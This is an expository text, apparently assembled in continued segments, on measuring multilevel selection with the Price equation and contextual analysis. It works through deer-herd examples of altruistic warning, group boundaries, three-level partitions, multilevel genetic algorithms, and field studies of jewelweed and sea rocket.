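A causal graph represents what a biologist believes about causes, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For Population 1, arrows run from a deer's own warning and from the herd's share of warners to the deer's number of fawns. For Population 4, the arrows run from the deer's own warning and from the grass, but not from the share of warners. Krupp notes that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow allows for an effect of any size and leaving it out rules the effect out.

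The graph for Population 4 must also account for the link between grass and warners. Perhaps warners prefer the valley, in which case an arrow runs from the grass to the share of warners. The grass is then a common cause of the herd's make-up and its success, and a biologist should hold it constant. But the arrow might run the other way if the valley is open country where only a herd with many warners dares to graze. Warners then benefit their herd by giving it access to better grass, and holding the grass constant would remove the effect the biologist is looking for. The fawn counts fit all these graphs equally well, so the biologist has to choose among them using other knowledge of the animals.

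The same point can be put in terms of equations. Let S be 1 for a deer in the valley and 0 for a deer elsewhere, so that the fitness rule for Population 4 is w = 6 − z + 3S. Substituting this into the covariance gives

Cov(w, z) = −Var(z) + 3·Cov(S, z) = −0.25 + 0.45.

Contextual analysis also gives a group part of +0.45, but here all of it comes from the association between warning and good grass. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the traits by construction, but the omitted causes of fitness may be correlated with them. A researcher who interprets a slope as an effect has to assume that these causes are uncorrelated with the traits.

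Okasha and Otsuka interpret the terms of the Price equation causally only with added assumptions. The equation's exactness cannot replace those assumptions. Frank points out that it would balance even if one matched descendants to ancestors arbitrarily. Krupp adds that even selection and transmission are hard to separate as causes, because fitness appears in both terms. If the fawns of fast deer are slower than their parents, an increase in the number of fawns that fast deer leave changes both terms. The alternative version of the equation only moves the problem into the covariance.

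### The herd's average as a variable

If one silent deer in herd A begins to warn, the herd's share of warners rises from 0.8 to 0.9. This link is arithmetical, not causal. A causal link, such as the one from grass to fawns, could in principle fail, but nine warners out of ten is always a share of 0.9. No experiment could change the share without changing some deer's behaviour, which is the supervenience that troubled Bourrat. Krupp marks such links with double lines to distinguish them from causal arrows, while Thies and Watson leave them out of their graphs.

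The distinction affects the meaning of b1. In Population 1, b1 is −1 with the herd's share of warners held fixed. But if a deer starts to warn, the share stays the same only if another deer stops. If its nine herdmates carry on as before, the deer loses one fawn and gets back half, so its own output falls by 0.5. Its herdmates gain half a fawn each, and the herd's output rises by four. In Population 4, the same change would make the deer lose one fawn, do nothing for the others, and lower the herd's output by one.

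Krupp treats the gap between −1 and −0.5 as collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and holding it constant creates an association between those causes even if they were independent. The herd's share of warners depends on a deer's own behaviour and that of its herdmates, so when the share is fixed, a deer that warns more must have herdmates that warn less. Krupp concludes that contextual analysis gives a biased estimate of the individual effect. This criticism is fair if a biologist reads b1 as the effect on a deer of changing its behaviour. It doesn't apply if the biologist wants only the comparison at a fixed share, or uses the groupmates' traits in the regression instead of the group mean.

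Averages also cause problems for rules for reading predictions off a causal graph, such as d-separation. This rule identifies which variables should be statistically independent once certain others are held constant. Suppose we know the share of warners in a herd of ten deer and how nine of them behave. We can then work out what the tenth does, and knowing its genes adds nothing to our knowledge of its behaviour. Ordinary d-separation, applied to a graph with an arrow from genes to behaviour, would still predict an association between the two. Anderson, in *Limits of Causal Modeling*, argues that the standard tools, which Okasha and the philosophers Glymour and French have applied to group selection, can lead to problems in such cases. Anderson calls for new kinds of graph and a revised definition of d-separation.

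### Okasha's graphs and the level of selection

Okasha came to think that much of the controversy arose because biologists want causal explanations but use statistical formulas. In a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, he argued that kin selection and multilevel selection can usually both give a correct expression for evolutionary change but need not describe its causes equally well. In his 2006 book, he had used causal graphs to explain his concepts but, as Kaplan recounts, reached his conclusions by comparing statistical methods. In 2016 he used the graphs to define the level of selection itself.

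According to Krupp's account of that work, selection acts at whichever level of fitness the trait affects directly. If an arrow runs from an individual's trait to individual fitness, selection is at the individual level. If it runs from a group's trait to the group's fitness, and the members share the result, selection is at the group level. Krupp compares the members of such a group to a ship's crew. Some sailors may thrive while others sicken, but they all depend in the same way on whether the ship gets back to harbour.

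This definition gives the answers most biologists want for Populations 2 and 3. Speed directly affects a deer's own survival, and a large deer that pushes a small one off the grass affects two individuals without changing what the herd produces. Population 4 has no group selection either, because warning affects only the warner. Population 1 is less clear, because two different mechanisms could produce the same fawn counts. If one snort sends the whole herd running and the deer escape or fail together, warning acts through the fate of the herd. If each snort alerts only a few neighbours, which then save themselves, Krupp would probably call it individual selection, since he rejects the view that helping relatives is group selection just because some families do better than others.

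Krupp is stricter than Okasha about what can have a group trait. Because an average only summarizes the members, he assigns traits and fitness to a "vehicle", something that links its members' fortunes through at least one causal path. Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) had already argued that models in which group properties affect the fitness of organisms do not identify a distinct group-level process of selection. On their view, an effect of the share of warners on each deer's number of fawns would not be enough to identify such a process, even if an experiment confirmed the effect.

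### Moving deer and changing herds

Sober proposed in 1984 that a group trait is a cause of fitness if moving an organism to a group with a different trait would change its chances of surviving and reproducing. Okasha notes that contextual analysis is based on much the same idea. We can apply this test without changing either herd's make-up by swapping a silent deer from herd A with one from herd B. The deer that leaves herd A has six fawns instead of nine in Population 1. The same happens in Population 4, because the deer leaves the valley as well as the warners.

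A better experiment is to keep herd A in its valley and replace six of its eight warners with silent deer. Herd A's original silent deer then leave six fawns instead of nine in Population 1, but still leave nine in Population 4. Exchanging the two herds' pastures while keeping each herd together changes the number of fawns in Population 4 but not in Population 1.

| Fawns per silent deer, before and after | Population 1 | Population 4 |
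|---|---|---|
| A silent deer moves from herd A to herd B | 9 → 6 | 9 → 6 |
| Herd A loses six warners but keeps its valley | 9 → 6 | 9 → 9 |
| Herd A keeps its members but moves to herd B's pasture | 9 → 9 | 9 → 6 |

Fencing the herd into the valley would give the wrong answer if warners allow the herd to use the valley. Without its warners, a fenced herd would do as well as before, but a free one would retreat to poorer grass and leave fewer fawns. Researchers who suspect this should run the experiment both with and without the fence.

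Replacing six deer also brings in strangers and breaks up families, either of which could reduce the number of fawns. A comparison herd in which researchers replace six warners with six other warners would show how much of any drop is due to the disturbance. With many herds, researchers could also assign deer to herds and herds to pastures at random, which is rarely practical with large wild animals but much easier with AI agents. Where no experiment is possible, a biologist can follow one herd in the same valley as its share of warners changes over the years. That rules out permanent features of the site as the cause, but not a run of good summers that coincides with an increase in warners.

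The water strider experiment needs a similar precaution. If aggressive males tend to live in pools with less food, a male's success would still vary with his pool's average aggression after researchers stopped the females from leaving, even if the males did not compete. Exchanging males between pools so that a pool's aggression is no longer correlated with its food supply would separate the two explanations.

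## How the drawing of group boundaries changes the estimate

The Price equation can be applied without knowing which animals belong to which group, whereas experiments that move deer between herds assume that the biologist knows this. Lehtonen points out that one can assign the members of a population without groups to invented groups and still get a nonzero between-group term.

### Shuffled herds as a baseline

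In Population 2, where speed helps only the deer that has it, ten of the twenty deer are fast. Suppose we ignore the herds and randomly split the deer into two lists of ten, which correspond to nothing in the deer's lives. One list might get six fast deer and the other four. Each list's mean then differs from the population's by 0.1, so the variance between lists is 0.01 and the between-list term is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Over all possible splits, this term averages 0.053 out of a total of 1.00.

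Dividing N individuals at random into G equal groups gives an expected between-group share of (G − 1)/(N − 1), which is 1/19 here. For ten random pairs, the expected share would be 9/19, so nearly half the selection for speed would appear to act between pairs.

A permutation test uses such shuffles as a baseline. Each deer keeps its trait and its number of fawns, and only its herd changes. The biologist recalculates the between-herd term for thousands of shuffles and counts how many give a value at least as high as the real one. In Population 2, the real value is 0.36, and 2.3% of shuffles give a value at least that high. Population 1, where warners protect their herdmates, has the same between-herd term, but none of the other 92,377 ways of dividing its deer into two herds of ten gives a value as high.

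These results make it unlikely that the herds are arbitrary lists. But a between-herd term can exceed the baseline because similar deer gather, because the herd affects its members' fitness, or for both reasons. Population 2 passes the test for the first reason alone. Population 4, where richer grass explains herd A's success, has the same figures as Population 1 and passes just as easily. If the herds also differ in age, the biologist should exchange only deer of the same age, or the test may detect only that older deer live together.

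### What makes individuals a group

Groups are easiest to define by location, such as a pond, nest or pasture, but animals that share a pasture may ignore one another, and a snort may be heard in the next pasture. Wilson (1975), in *A Theory of Group Selection*, instead defines groups by what organisms do together. Before dispersing, organisms often mate, compete, feed and meet predators within "trait-groups" smaller than the local breeding population, so that population contains multiple groups.

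Sober and Wilson later defined a group as the individuals whose traits affect one another's fitness, so membership depends on the trait being studied. Two deer may belong to the same group for warning, because each hears the other's snorts, but to different groups for grazing, because they never compete for the same grass.

This criterion doesn't always produce groups. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, imagines individuals on a square grid, each affecting only the four next to it. To divide a population into groups, a relation such as "affects the fitness of" has to be transitive, meaning that if a affects b and b affects c, then a must affect c. The relation isn't transitive on the grid, and although counting indirect effects would make it so, that would also put the whole population into one group, with no other group to compete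 against.

One could instead treat each individual as the centre of its own cross-shaped group of five. Each individual would then belong to five groups, so the calculation would count its offspring five times. An individual on the arm of a cross would also have three of its four neighbours outside that group, so most of what determined its contribution would be outside the group too.

If a biologist imposes boundaries anyway, the Price equation's split between levels depends on where they fall. In one example, twenty deer live around a lake, and each hears only the deer on either side of it. In order around the lake are five warners, five silent deer, five more warners and five more silent deer. Each deer leaves w = 5 − z + 4X fawns, where X is the share of its two neighbours that warn. The total change due to selection, w̄Δz̄, is +0.35. If the boundaries fall between the warners and the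 silent deer, the Price equation assigns all of this change to the between-group term. If every boundary moves two deer to the right, each group is a mixture of three and two, and the between-group term falls to 0.03, with the other 0.32 within groups. A regression of w on z and X gives slopes of −1 and 4 wherever the boundaries are.

### A context or a real group

This difference between the methods reflects an older disagreement about the role of groups. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith compare two equivalent descriptions, a contextual one that assigns fitness only to individuals and a collective one that assigns it to groups. Sober and Wilson accept that the contextual approach predicts the right outcome, but think that only a multilevel description explains it. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith find that each approach helps them see different things, and they recommend switching between the two.

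Godfrey-Smith's later paper limits that advice. Switching between descriptions is possible only if the population divides, at least approximately, into non-arbitrary groups. A little overlap between groups does no harm, but on the grid only the contextual description is available. Altruism can still evolve there because it requires altruists to live near other altruists but doesn't require group boundaries, which is also why warning spreads around the lake.

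Birch (2018), in *Kin selection, group selection, and the varieties of population structure*, treats the difference between kin selection and group selection as one of degree, depending on how the population is structured. That fits the many real populations that lie between separate herds and a continuous grid. But for a population like the one around the lake, Godfrey-Smith's objection to multilevel description is convincing, because a between-group term that drops from 0.35 to 0.03 when only the group boundaries change doesn't measure anything about the deer.

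### Leaving the individual out of its group's mean

The regression for the lake used X, the mean trait of a deer's neighbours, excluding the deer itself. Okasha calls this the neighbour approach and bases it on Leonard Nunney's 1985 work. Bourrat explains that the approach leaves out the individual because an animal can interact with its neighbours but not with itself. Lehtonen shows that the same regression underlies the usual form of kin selection theory, while contextual analysis matches a version in which relatedness includes an individual's relatedness to itself.

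If a herd has n members, its mean is made up of one part the deer's own trait and n − 1 parts its neighbours':

Z = z/n + X(n − 1)/n.

Substituting this into w = a + b1·z + b2·Z + e gives

w = a + (b1 + b2/n)·z + (b2(n − 1)/n)·X + e.

In Population 1, where b1 is −1, b2 is 5 and n is 10, the slope on a deer's own behaviour becomes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the slope on its neighbours' behaviour becomes 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. The fitted numbers of fawns don't change. For example, a warner in herd A has seven warners among its nine neighbours, so its fitted number is still 5 − 0.5 + 4.5 × 7/9 = 8 fawns.

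The slope of −0.5 is the net loss to a deer that starts to warn while its herdmates don't change their behavior. The two parts of the total change are now −0.125 and +0.325 instead of −0.25 and +0.45, but they still sum to 0.20.

The conversion requires herds of equal size. If the same fitness rule held in herds of five and of twenty, a warner would get back a whole fawn in the small herd and a quarter of a fawn in the large one, so no single slope on z would describe both.

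Like contextual analysis, the neighbour approach detects no group selection in Population 2. It still detects some in Population 3, even though every herd there leaves the same number of fawns. The two methods give different results when groups form at random in a large population. A deer that warns is then no more likely than any other to have neighbours that warn, so X and z are uncorrelated and the neighbour approach gives a group part of zero, however much a deer's neighbours affect its fitness. Contextual analysis would give a group part of +0.125 for random herds of ten under the fitness rule of Population 1. In *Altruism, Group Selection and Correlated Interaction*, Okasha asks whether group selection itself requires altruists to associate with one another, and finds that the better argument that it does depends on how one models multilevel selection.

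Nunney and others explain altruism in populations without group boundaries as selection between groups overcoming selection within them. Godfrey-Smith objects that these populations have no groups for selection to act between. The objection does not affect the regression, because a biologist can report that neighbours' warning adds 4 fawns per unit of X around the lake without calling the neighbours a group.

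### Weak and strong altruism

The slope on an individual's own trait can change sign if warning does less harm to the warner. With a direct loss of only 0.3 fawns per warner in Population 1, b1 would be −0.3, but the slope in the neighbour approach would be −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2. Warners would still leave fewer fawns than their silent herdmates, but each would leave more than if it had kept quiet.

Rogers (1990), in *Group Selection by Selective Emigration*, notes that Wilson calls such behaviour weak altruism and Nunney calls it benevolence. Altruism is strong if the altruist's own share of the benefit doesn't cover the cost, as in the original Population 1. Fontanari and Santos (2024) use "strong" for the case where the altruist gets no share at all, and say that such altruism needs either association among altruists or punishment of non-contributors.

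Some biologists, including Nunney, don't count weak altruism as real altruism. Fletcher and Doebeli disagree in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009). They use a game in which each cooperator produces a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and all N members of its group share the benefit equally. A cooperator gains b/N − c from its own act, which is positive if the altruism is weak and negative if it is strong. In a group with k cooperators, a cooperator gets help from k − 1 others, while a defector gets help from k. The defector therefore does better than the cooperator by c, whether the altruism is weak or strong.

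The distinction between weak and strong altruism matters when groups form at random, because cooperators and defectors then receive the same help from others on average. They differ only in what cooperators gain or lose from their own acts, so weak altruism spreads and strong altruism declines. When groups form in other ways, strong altruism can spread and weak altruism can decline. For example, if every herd of ten had exactly one warner and warners gave up 0.3 fawns to warn, warners would leave 5.2 fawns and silent deer 5.5.

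Hamilton's rule covers all these cases. The average warner has b1 + b2·R more fawns than the average silent deer, where R is again the between-group fraction of the variance.

| How herds of ten form | R | Difference if warning costs 0.3 fawns | Difference if warning costs 1 fawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of warners in every herd | 0 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| At random from a large population | 0.10 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
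| As in Population 1 | 0.36 | +1.5 | +0.8 |

Rogers compared more realistic migration patterns with random regrouping, using a model in which groups with more altruists send out more emigrants. He measured the opportunity for this kind of group selection on a scale where random regrouping scores 1. At a score of 2, altruism can spread even if altruists recover only half the fitness they give up. Scores ranged from 0.5 to 1.6 when migrants came from anywhere or from adjacent groups on a grid. Most estimates from human populations were between 0.5 and 2.8. The exception was a genetic estimate of about 71 for settlements around the Arctic Ocean. These settlements form a ring, so distant ones exchange people only through many others. Migration rates for the same settlements gave only 2.8, and Rogers warns that differences between groups in a ring take so long to build up that the high figure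 may not be very informative about selection.

### Groups recorded at the wrong scale

Even when real groups exist, a biologist may record groups that are too large or too small. Suppose each herd in Population 1 consists of two bands of five. Herd A has five warners in one band and three in the other, and herd B has two in one band and none in the other. In one version, the whole herd hears a warner's snort, as before. In the other, only the warner's own band hears it, and the fitness rule uses the share of warners in the band instead of the share in the herd. The table shows what a biologist would find by recording bands or herds in each version.

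| Who hears a snort | Groups recorded | Price: within | Price: between | Slope on own trait | Slope on group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole herd | Herds | −0.16 | +0.36 | −1 | 5 |
| Whole herd | Bands | −0.12 | +0.32 | −1 | 3.46 |
| Band only | Bands | −0.12 | +0.52 | −1 | 5 |
| Band only | Herds | +0.04 | +0.36 | +0.25 | 3.75 |

Recording groups that are too large distorts the estimate most. If only the band hears a snort but the biologist records herds, warning appears to benefit the warner. The within-group part of the Price equation and the individual part of contextual analysis are then both positive, and the biologist could mistake altruism for self-interest. This happens because most of herd A's warners live in the band where everyone warns, so comparing warners with silent deer across the herd mixes the fitness a deer loses by warning with the fitness it gains by living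 among other warners.

Recording bands as the groups when the whole herd hears the snort is a less serious error for contextual analysis. All the deer in a band belong to the same herd, so comparing them still correctly shows that a deer that warns has one fewer fawn as a result. The slope on the group mean falls to 3.46 because a band's share of warners only partly reflects the herd's. But that share varies more between bands than between herds, which offsets the lower slope, so the two parts of the change are still −0.25 and +0.45. The Price partition does change, and so do the results of the neighbour approach, where the slope on own behaviour becomes −0.31 instead of −0.5.

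The right scale may also differ between traits in the same animals, since deer might compete for grass over a few metres but hear an alarm across a whole valley. Including both the band mean and the herd mean in one regression can help to identify the right scale. In this example, the slope is 5 on the mean of whichever group hears the snort and zero on the other mean.

The same approach works without boundaries. In the jewelweed study, 25-centimetre circles give every plant its own overlapping neighbourhood. Adding a separate count for plants between 25 and 50 centimetres away would show whether more distant neighbours matter. If that count had a clear effect on fitness with the nearer plants held constant, the original circle would probably be too small. The exception would be if something else that varies over the same distance, such as soil moisture, explained the effect.

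## Populations with three or more levels

Bands of deer can belong to a herd, and several herds can share a region. Selection could in principle act at each of these levels. Contextual analysis handles an extra level by adding another mean to the regression. With the Price equation, a biologist can repeat the step that separated herds from individual deer for each additional level.

### Expanding the last term again

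Let region r have mean trait Zᵣ and mean fitness Wᵣ, both averaged over all its deer. With regions as the parents, the equation reads

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(Wᵣ, Zᵣ) + E(WᵣΔZᵣ).

For any one region, WᵣΔZᵣ has the same form as the left side of the equation, a mean fitness multiplied by a change in a mean trait. The equation therefore applies to that region alone, with its herds as the parents:

WᵣΔZᵣ = Covᵣ(Wₖ, Zₖ) + Eᵣ(WₖΔZₖ),

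where the subscript r means that the covariance and the average run over the herds of that region. The last term again contains a change within a group, this time a herd. If fawns have exactly their parents' trait, WₖΔZₖ equals Covₖ(w, z), as in the two-level equation. Substituting both results gives

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(Wᵣ, Zᵣ) + E[Covᵣ(Wₖ, Zₖ)] + E[Covₖ(w, z)].

These terms measure selection between regions, between herds in the same region, and between deer in the same herd. If fawns differ from their parents, the transmission term E(wδ) remains. One could expand it too, because a deer is a group of cells. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives the same derivation and extends it to parts within individuals.

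Price published the expansion in 1972 and Hamilton developed it in 1975. Hamilton recalls, in a passage quoted by ProSocial World, telephoning Price some months before Price's death to say how much better he now understood group selection "acting at one level or at many". Frank traces nearly all modern discussion of multilevel selection to these two papers, although contextual analysis arose separately.

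### Four herds in two regions

Suppose herds C and D live in region 1, and herds E and F in region 2. Each herd has ten deer, and warning works as in Population 1, so w = 5 − z + 5Z, where Z is the share of warners in the deer's own herd.

| | Herd C | Herd D | Herd E | Herd F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of warners | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fawns per warner | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
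| Fawns per silent deer | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Fawns per deer | 8.6 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

Region 1 averages 8.2 fawns per deer with 80% warners, and region 2 averages 5.8 with 20%. Each region differs from the whole population by 0.3 in its share of warners and by 1.2 in mean fitness, so the between-region term is +0.36. Each herd differs from its region by 0.1 in share and 0.4 in fitness, so the term for herds within regions is +0.04. Within herds, a warner leaves one fawn fewer than a silent deer and the variance in warning averages 0.15, so the within-herd term is −0.15. The total is 0.25, and dividing by the mean fitness of 7 gives a rise of 0.036 in the share of warners. Counting fawns gives the same result, since 150 of the 280 are warners, a share of 0.536 compared with 0.5 among the parents.

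Leaving out a level merges two of the terms. A biologist who recorded herds but not regions would find +0.40 between herds and −0.15 within them. One who recorded regions but not herds would find +0.36 between regions and −0.11 within them, and could not tell that the −0.11 combines two opposing effects.

The region term is the largest of the three, although regions have no effect on fitness. Region 1 does well only because it contains herds C and D, so its success is a by-product, as in the running-speed example but one level higher. The four herds can be paired in three ways, which give region terms of 0.36, 0.04 and 0. Random pairing would therefore give 0.13 on average, and 0.36 one time in three. A permutation test for regions has to shuffle whole herds rather than individual deer, and four herds are far too few for it.

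### Adding the region to the regression

Contextual analysis can test for an effect of the region directly, using the regression

w = a + b1·z + b2·Zₖ + b3·Zᵣ + e.

For the four herds, b1 is −1, b2 is 5 and b3 is 0, because two deer that behave alike in herds with the same share of warners leave the same number of fawns in either region. The region's part of the change is b3·Var(Zᵣ), which is also zero. The same slopes give the Price terms:

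| Level | Price term, from the slopes | Price | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | (b1 + b2 + b3)·Var(Zᵣ) | +0.36 | 0 |
| Herd | (b1 + b2)·(Var(Zₖ) − Var(Zᵣ)) | +0.04 | +0.50 |
| Deer | b1·(Var(z) − Var(Zₖ)) | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Total | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the Price partition, the slope at each level includes effects from that level and every level below it. An effect on individual deer contributes to all three terms, and an effect of the herd contributes to the upper two, so the highest-level term can include by-products from the most levels.

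Suppose wolves also tend to avoid regions where many deer warn, which adds 2Zᵣ fawns per deer. Then b3 is 2, the contextual part for regions is +0.18, and the Price term for regions rises from 0.36 to 0.54. Only this increase comes from the wolves avoiding those regions. *Beyond formal equivalence* argues more generally that sometimes only part of a between-group difference corresponds to selection at the higher level, and that contextual analysis may then represent the causes better.

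With real data, b3 would be hard to estimate. Nine tenths of the variance in the herds' shares of warners lies between the two regions, and this collinearity makes the sampling variance of b3 ten times what it would otherwise be. A study of regional selection also needs many regions.

### What the expansion requires

The multilevel Price equation places few restrictions on what counts as a group. Frank notes that groups need not have spatial or biological meaning, and that the descendants of a group need not form a group. Groups need not coexist, either. LaGatta shows that the evolutionary biologist Sean Rice's equation for chance events is the multilevel equation with possible conditions in place of groups. A biologist could, for example, treat mild and harsh winters as the top level and average over both.

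The expansion requires complete nesting, with each deer in one herd and each herd in one region. Gardner likewise assigns every individual to a single group before dividing selection into levels. As in the two-level equation, the averages must also weight each herd and region by its number of deer.

The Price expansion averages the same trait at every level, so it also requires that average to be biologically relevant at each one. The average may matter less as the groups get larger. A herd's share of warners affects how soon its members hear of a wolf, but a region's share may only summarize its herds. The distance between herds may matter instead, and it is not a trait of any single deer or herd. Contextual analysis can use that distance as the regional trait, whereas the Price expansion has no separate term for it.

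Some deer might feed with one herd by day and rest with another at night. Counting such a deer once in each herd would count its fawns twice. Counting it as half a member of each herd corrects the total, but the split of selection between levels then depends on the chosen weights. If every deer belongs to a day herd and a night herd, and neither set of herds is nested in the other, contextual analysis can still be used, because the regression can include the day herd's mean and the night herd's mean as separate traits.

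When herds move between regions, the region term can depend on which season's map is used. If herds C and D spend the winter in the same region, but C spends the summer with E and D spends it with F, the region term is 0.36 on the winter map and 0.04 on the summer map. Both calculations are correct, and both give a total of 0.25. The biologist has to decide which season's neighbours matter, perhaps by finding out when wolves kill the most deer.

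When individual deer move, their fawns still count towards the parent's herd, and so towards that herd's region. Frank's version of the equation allows fractional assignment, so a fawn with two parents can count as half a fawn for each. If the parents come from different regions, half the fawn counts towards each region.

The equation must be extended when newcomers have no parents in the study population. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) notes that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith did this in 2009, covering both migration and multiple parents. LaGatta explains that their version adds a third term for offspring whose parents are not in the population. Suppose twenty young warners from elsewhere join the 280 fawns of the four herds. The share of warners rises to 170 out of 300, or 0.567, instead of 0.536. The extra 0.031 is due to migration, and assigning it to any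 of the three levels would exaggerate selection there.

### When groups reproduce as well as individuals

In the deer example, only deer reproduce, and the fitness of a herd or region is an average over its members. *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* (Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues, 2024) studies a genetic algorithm in which groups reproduce too. A genetic algorithm is a program that searches for good solutions by copying the better candidates, usually with random changes. In this one, the candidates belong to groups, which belong to larger groups. At each step the program picks one level at random and replaces the units at that level with copies, copying fitter units more often. Units compete only within the next larger group, and a copied group brings all its members with it.

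For the case without mutation, Warrell and colleagues derived what they call a mixed multilevel Price equation:

E(Δz̄) = Σ pₗ·Cov(z, ωₗ).

Here pₗ is the probability that level l reproduces, and ωₗ is the expected number of copies per individual when it does. All groups at a level have the same size, so relative fitness is the same whether we count copies of groups or copies of individuals. The distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 therefore does not affect the result of a single step.

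The probabilities that each level reproduces can decide whether a trait spreads. Suppose the four herds reproduced in this way, with each unit copied in proportion to its fawns per deer in the table. The share of warners would change on average by −0.022 in a step when deer reproduced, +0.006 when herds did and +0.051 when regions did. If the three levels were equally likely to reproduce, the share would rise by an average of 0.012 per step. If deer reproduced in eight steps out of ten, and herds and regions in one each, it would fall by 0.012. The ordinary expansion has no such probabilities, because all its terms describe the same round of births.

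Frank allows for different speeds in another way, by adding up many rounds of change within groups for each round of selection between them. Some machine-learning methods have this structure, with several programs each learning for many steps before a copy of a strong one replaces a weak one.

Warrell and colleagues also asked when selection at one level lowers fitness at another. In their model, a group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitnesses plus a bonus, which is κ times the similarity of its members. Without the bonus, average fitness is never expected to fall at any level. This case resembles selection for speed, where a group does well only because its members do.

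The bonus can create conflict between levels. For example, suppose one type of individual has fitness 0.6 and another 0.4, and the population consists of one mixed pair and one pair of the less fit type. The formula gives the mixed pair a similarity of 0.5 and the uniform pair a similarity of 1, so their fitnesses are 1 + 0.5κ and 0.8 + κ. Once κ exceeds 0.4, the uniform pair is fitter, so reproduction by pairs favours the less fit type even though reproduction by individuals still favours the fitter type. If the two levels are equally likely to reproduce, average individual fitness is expected to fall only when κ exceeds 2.8.

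Warrell and colleagues proved that if the bonus is large enough and all levels are equally likely, then for each level below the highest reproducing one, there is some population in which that level's average fitness is expected to fall. For the highest reproducing level, no such population exists with two types in two groups of two, but a computer search found examples for every group size above five that they tried.

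They then tested the model on a small version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Each run had 64 candidate routes through five cities, divided into four large groups, each containing four small groups of four routes. In one of the five runs, fitness generally rose at all three levels. In another, it rose for routes and small groups but generally fell for large groups, and a third seemed to show the reverse. These patterns are consistent with conflict between levels, but they could have other causes, because the runs lasted only five steps and included mutation.

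Warrell and colleagues also tried to estimate the positions of the cities, and hence the fitness of each route, from the final populations alone. The estimates generally improved when the program also simulated possible ancestries backwards from the final population. However, the researchers supplied the number of levels, the group structure and the size of the bonus, so the test did not show whether the method could discover unspecified levels. A complete record of which units were copied, and when, would remove the need to reconstruct their ancestry and show directly how often units at each level reproduced.

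## Measurements of group-level selection in wild populations

Field biologists have to use marked animals, collected seeds and repeated visits to work out who left how many offspring. Many have nevertheless tried to measure selection at more than one level. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,950 articles and found 280 such studies, 100 of them in natural populations. Twenty-five studies used contextual analysis to measure selection on both individual and group traits.

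Marín and colleagues counted any study that explicitly measured selection at different levels, even if the lower level mattered more, and left out articles that offered group selection only as a possible explanation. Their total of 280 is therefore a poor measure of how common or strong group selection is, and the designs and results of particular studies matter more. Two of the review's five authors, Conner Philson and Omar Eldakar, also led the marmot and water strider studies.

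### Plants and their neighbours

Plants stay in place, so their neighbours are easy to identify. In *Multilevel Selection in Natural-Populations of Impatiens-Capensis* (1995), Stevens and colleagues were the first to divide selection in a natural population between individuals and groups. They treated 25-centimetre circles of jewelweed as groups and measured survival for two years and seed production for one. Selection on individuals and selection on groups acted in opposite directions for survival and for seeds from self-pollinating flowers. For seeds from open flowers, only individual traits mattered.

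In *Kin Selection in the Annual Plant Impatiens capensis*, Kelly (1996) tested whether neighbours cause such differences. Kelly cut the growing tips off all the jewelweed within 30 centimetres of some plants and left the neighbours of others alone. In one dense patch, the cut neighbours grew more leaves, and the plants among them bore more fruit. In another patch a year later, plants with cut neighbours had more than twice the average fruit output of plants with uncut neighbours. In two sparser patches, cutting barely changed the neighbours and made no significant difference to the plants among them. Over seven comparisons, the change in a plant's output had a correlation of 0.98 with the change in its neighbours' leaf number. But cutting altered several traits, and in the dense patch it also left fewer neighbours alive, so it is unclear from the experiment which change mattered.

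The same data show how contextual analysis can miss a real group effect. Plants with leafy neighbours grew more leaves themselves. When Kelly added a plant's own leaf number to the analysis of the dense patch, the effect of its neighbours was no longer significant (P = 0.55), even though the experiment had demonstrated it. The neighbours acted through the plant's own growth, which the analysis now held constant.

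Sea rocket is an annual plant that grows on Great Lakes beaches, and its seeds often sprout in a tight clump beside their dead mother. Donohue (2003), in *The Influence of Neighbor Relatedness on Multilevel Selection*, planted clumps of 20 seedlings on a beach in Indiana. Some clumps contained only siblings. In the others, four siblings grew among 16 plants from another family or from a mixture of families. Fitness was the number of fruit segments, which usually hold one seed each. The regression included each plant's height and stem mass, along with its clump's averages for both. Each treatment had nearly 500 plants in 28 clumps.

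In a second experiment, Donohue (2004, *Density-Dependent Multilevel Selection in the Great Lakes Sea Rocket*) used only siblings and varied their spacing. The table gives the slopes as selection gradients, with fitness measured relative to the average and traits in standard deviations. A gradient of 1 means that a plant one standard deviation above average in the trait produces twice as many seeds as the average plant. Asterisks mark gradients significant at the 5% level.

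| Siblings grown | Own height | Own stem mass | Group height | Group stem mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in a clump (2003) | 0.42 | 1.43* | −0.90* | 1.36* |
| Four, each on its own (2004) | 0.62 | 3.12 | −0.76 | 1.14 |
| Eight in two rows (2004) | −1.52* | 3.59* | 2.11* | −1.81* |
| 20 in a clump (2004) | −3.10 | 5.73* | 0.30 | −0.31 |

In the first experiment, a plant did better if its own stem was heavy and if the stems in its clump were heavy, so selection favoured heavier stems at both levels. Clumps of larger plants also produced more fruit, which rules out soft selection. In the rows of eight, selection at the two levels acted in opposite directions on both traits.

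No group gradient was significant in the 2003 clumps where the four siblings had unrelated neighbours. However, the group gradients did not differ significantly between treatments when Donohue standardised traits within each treatment. The gradient for group stem mass differed significantly when all the plants were on a single scale, partly because sibling clumps vary more from one another. The effect of group height was no longer significant when Donohue calculated it from the neighbours alone.

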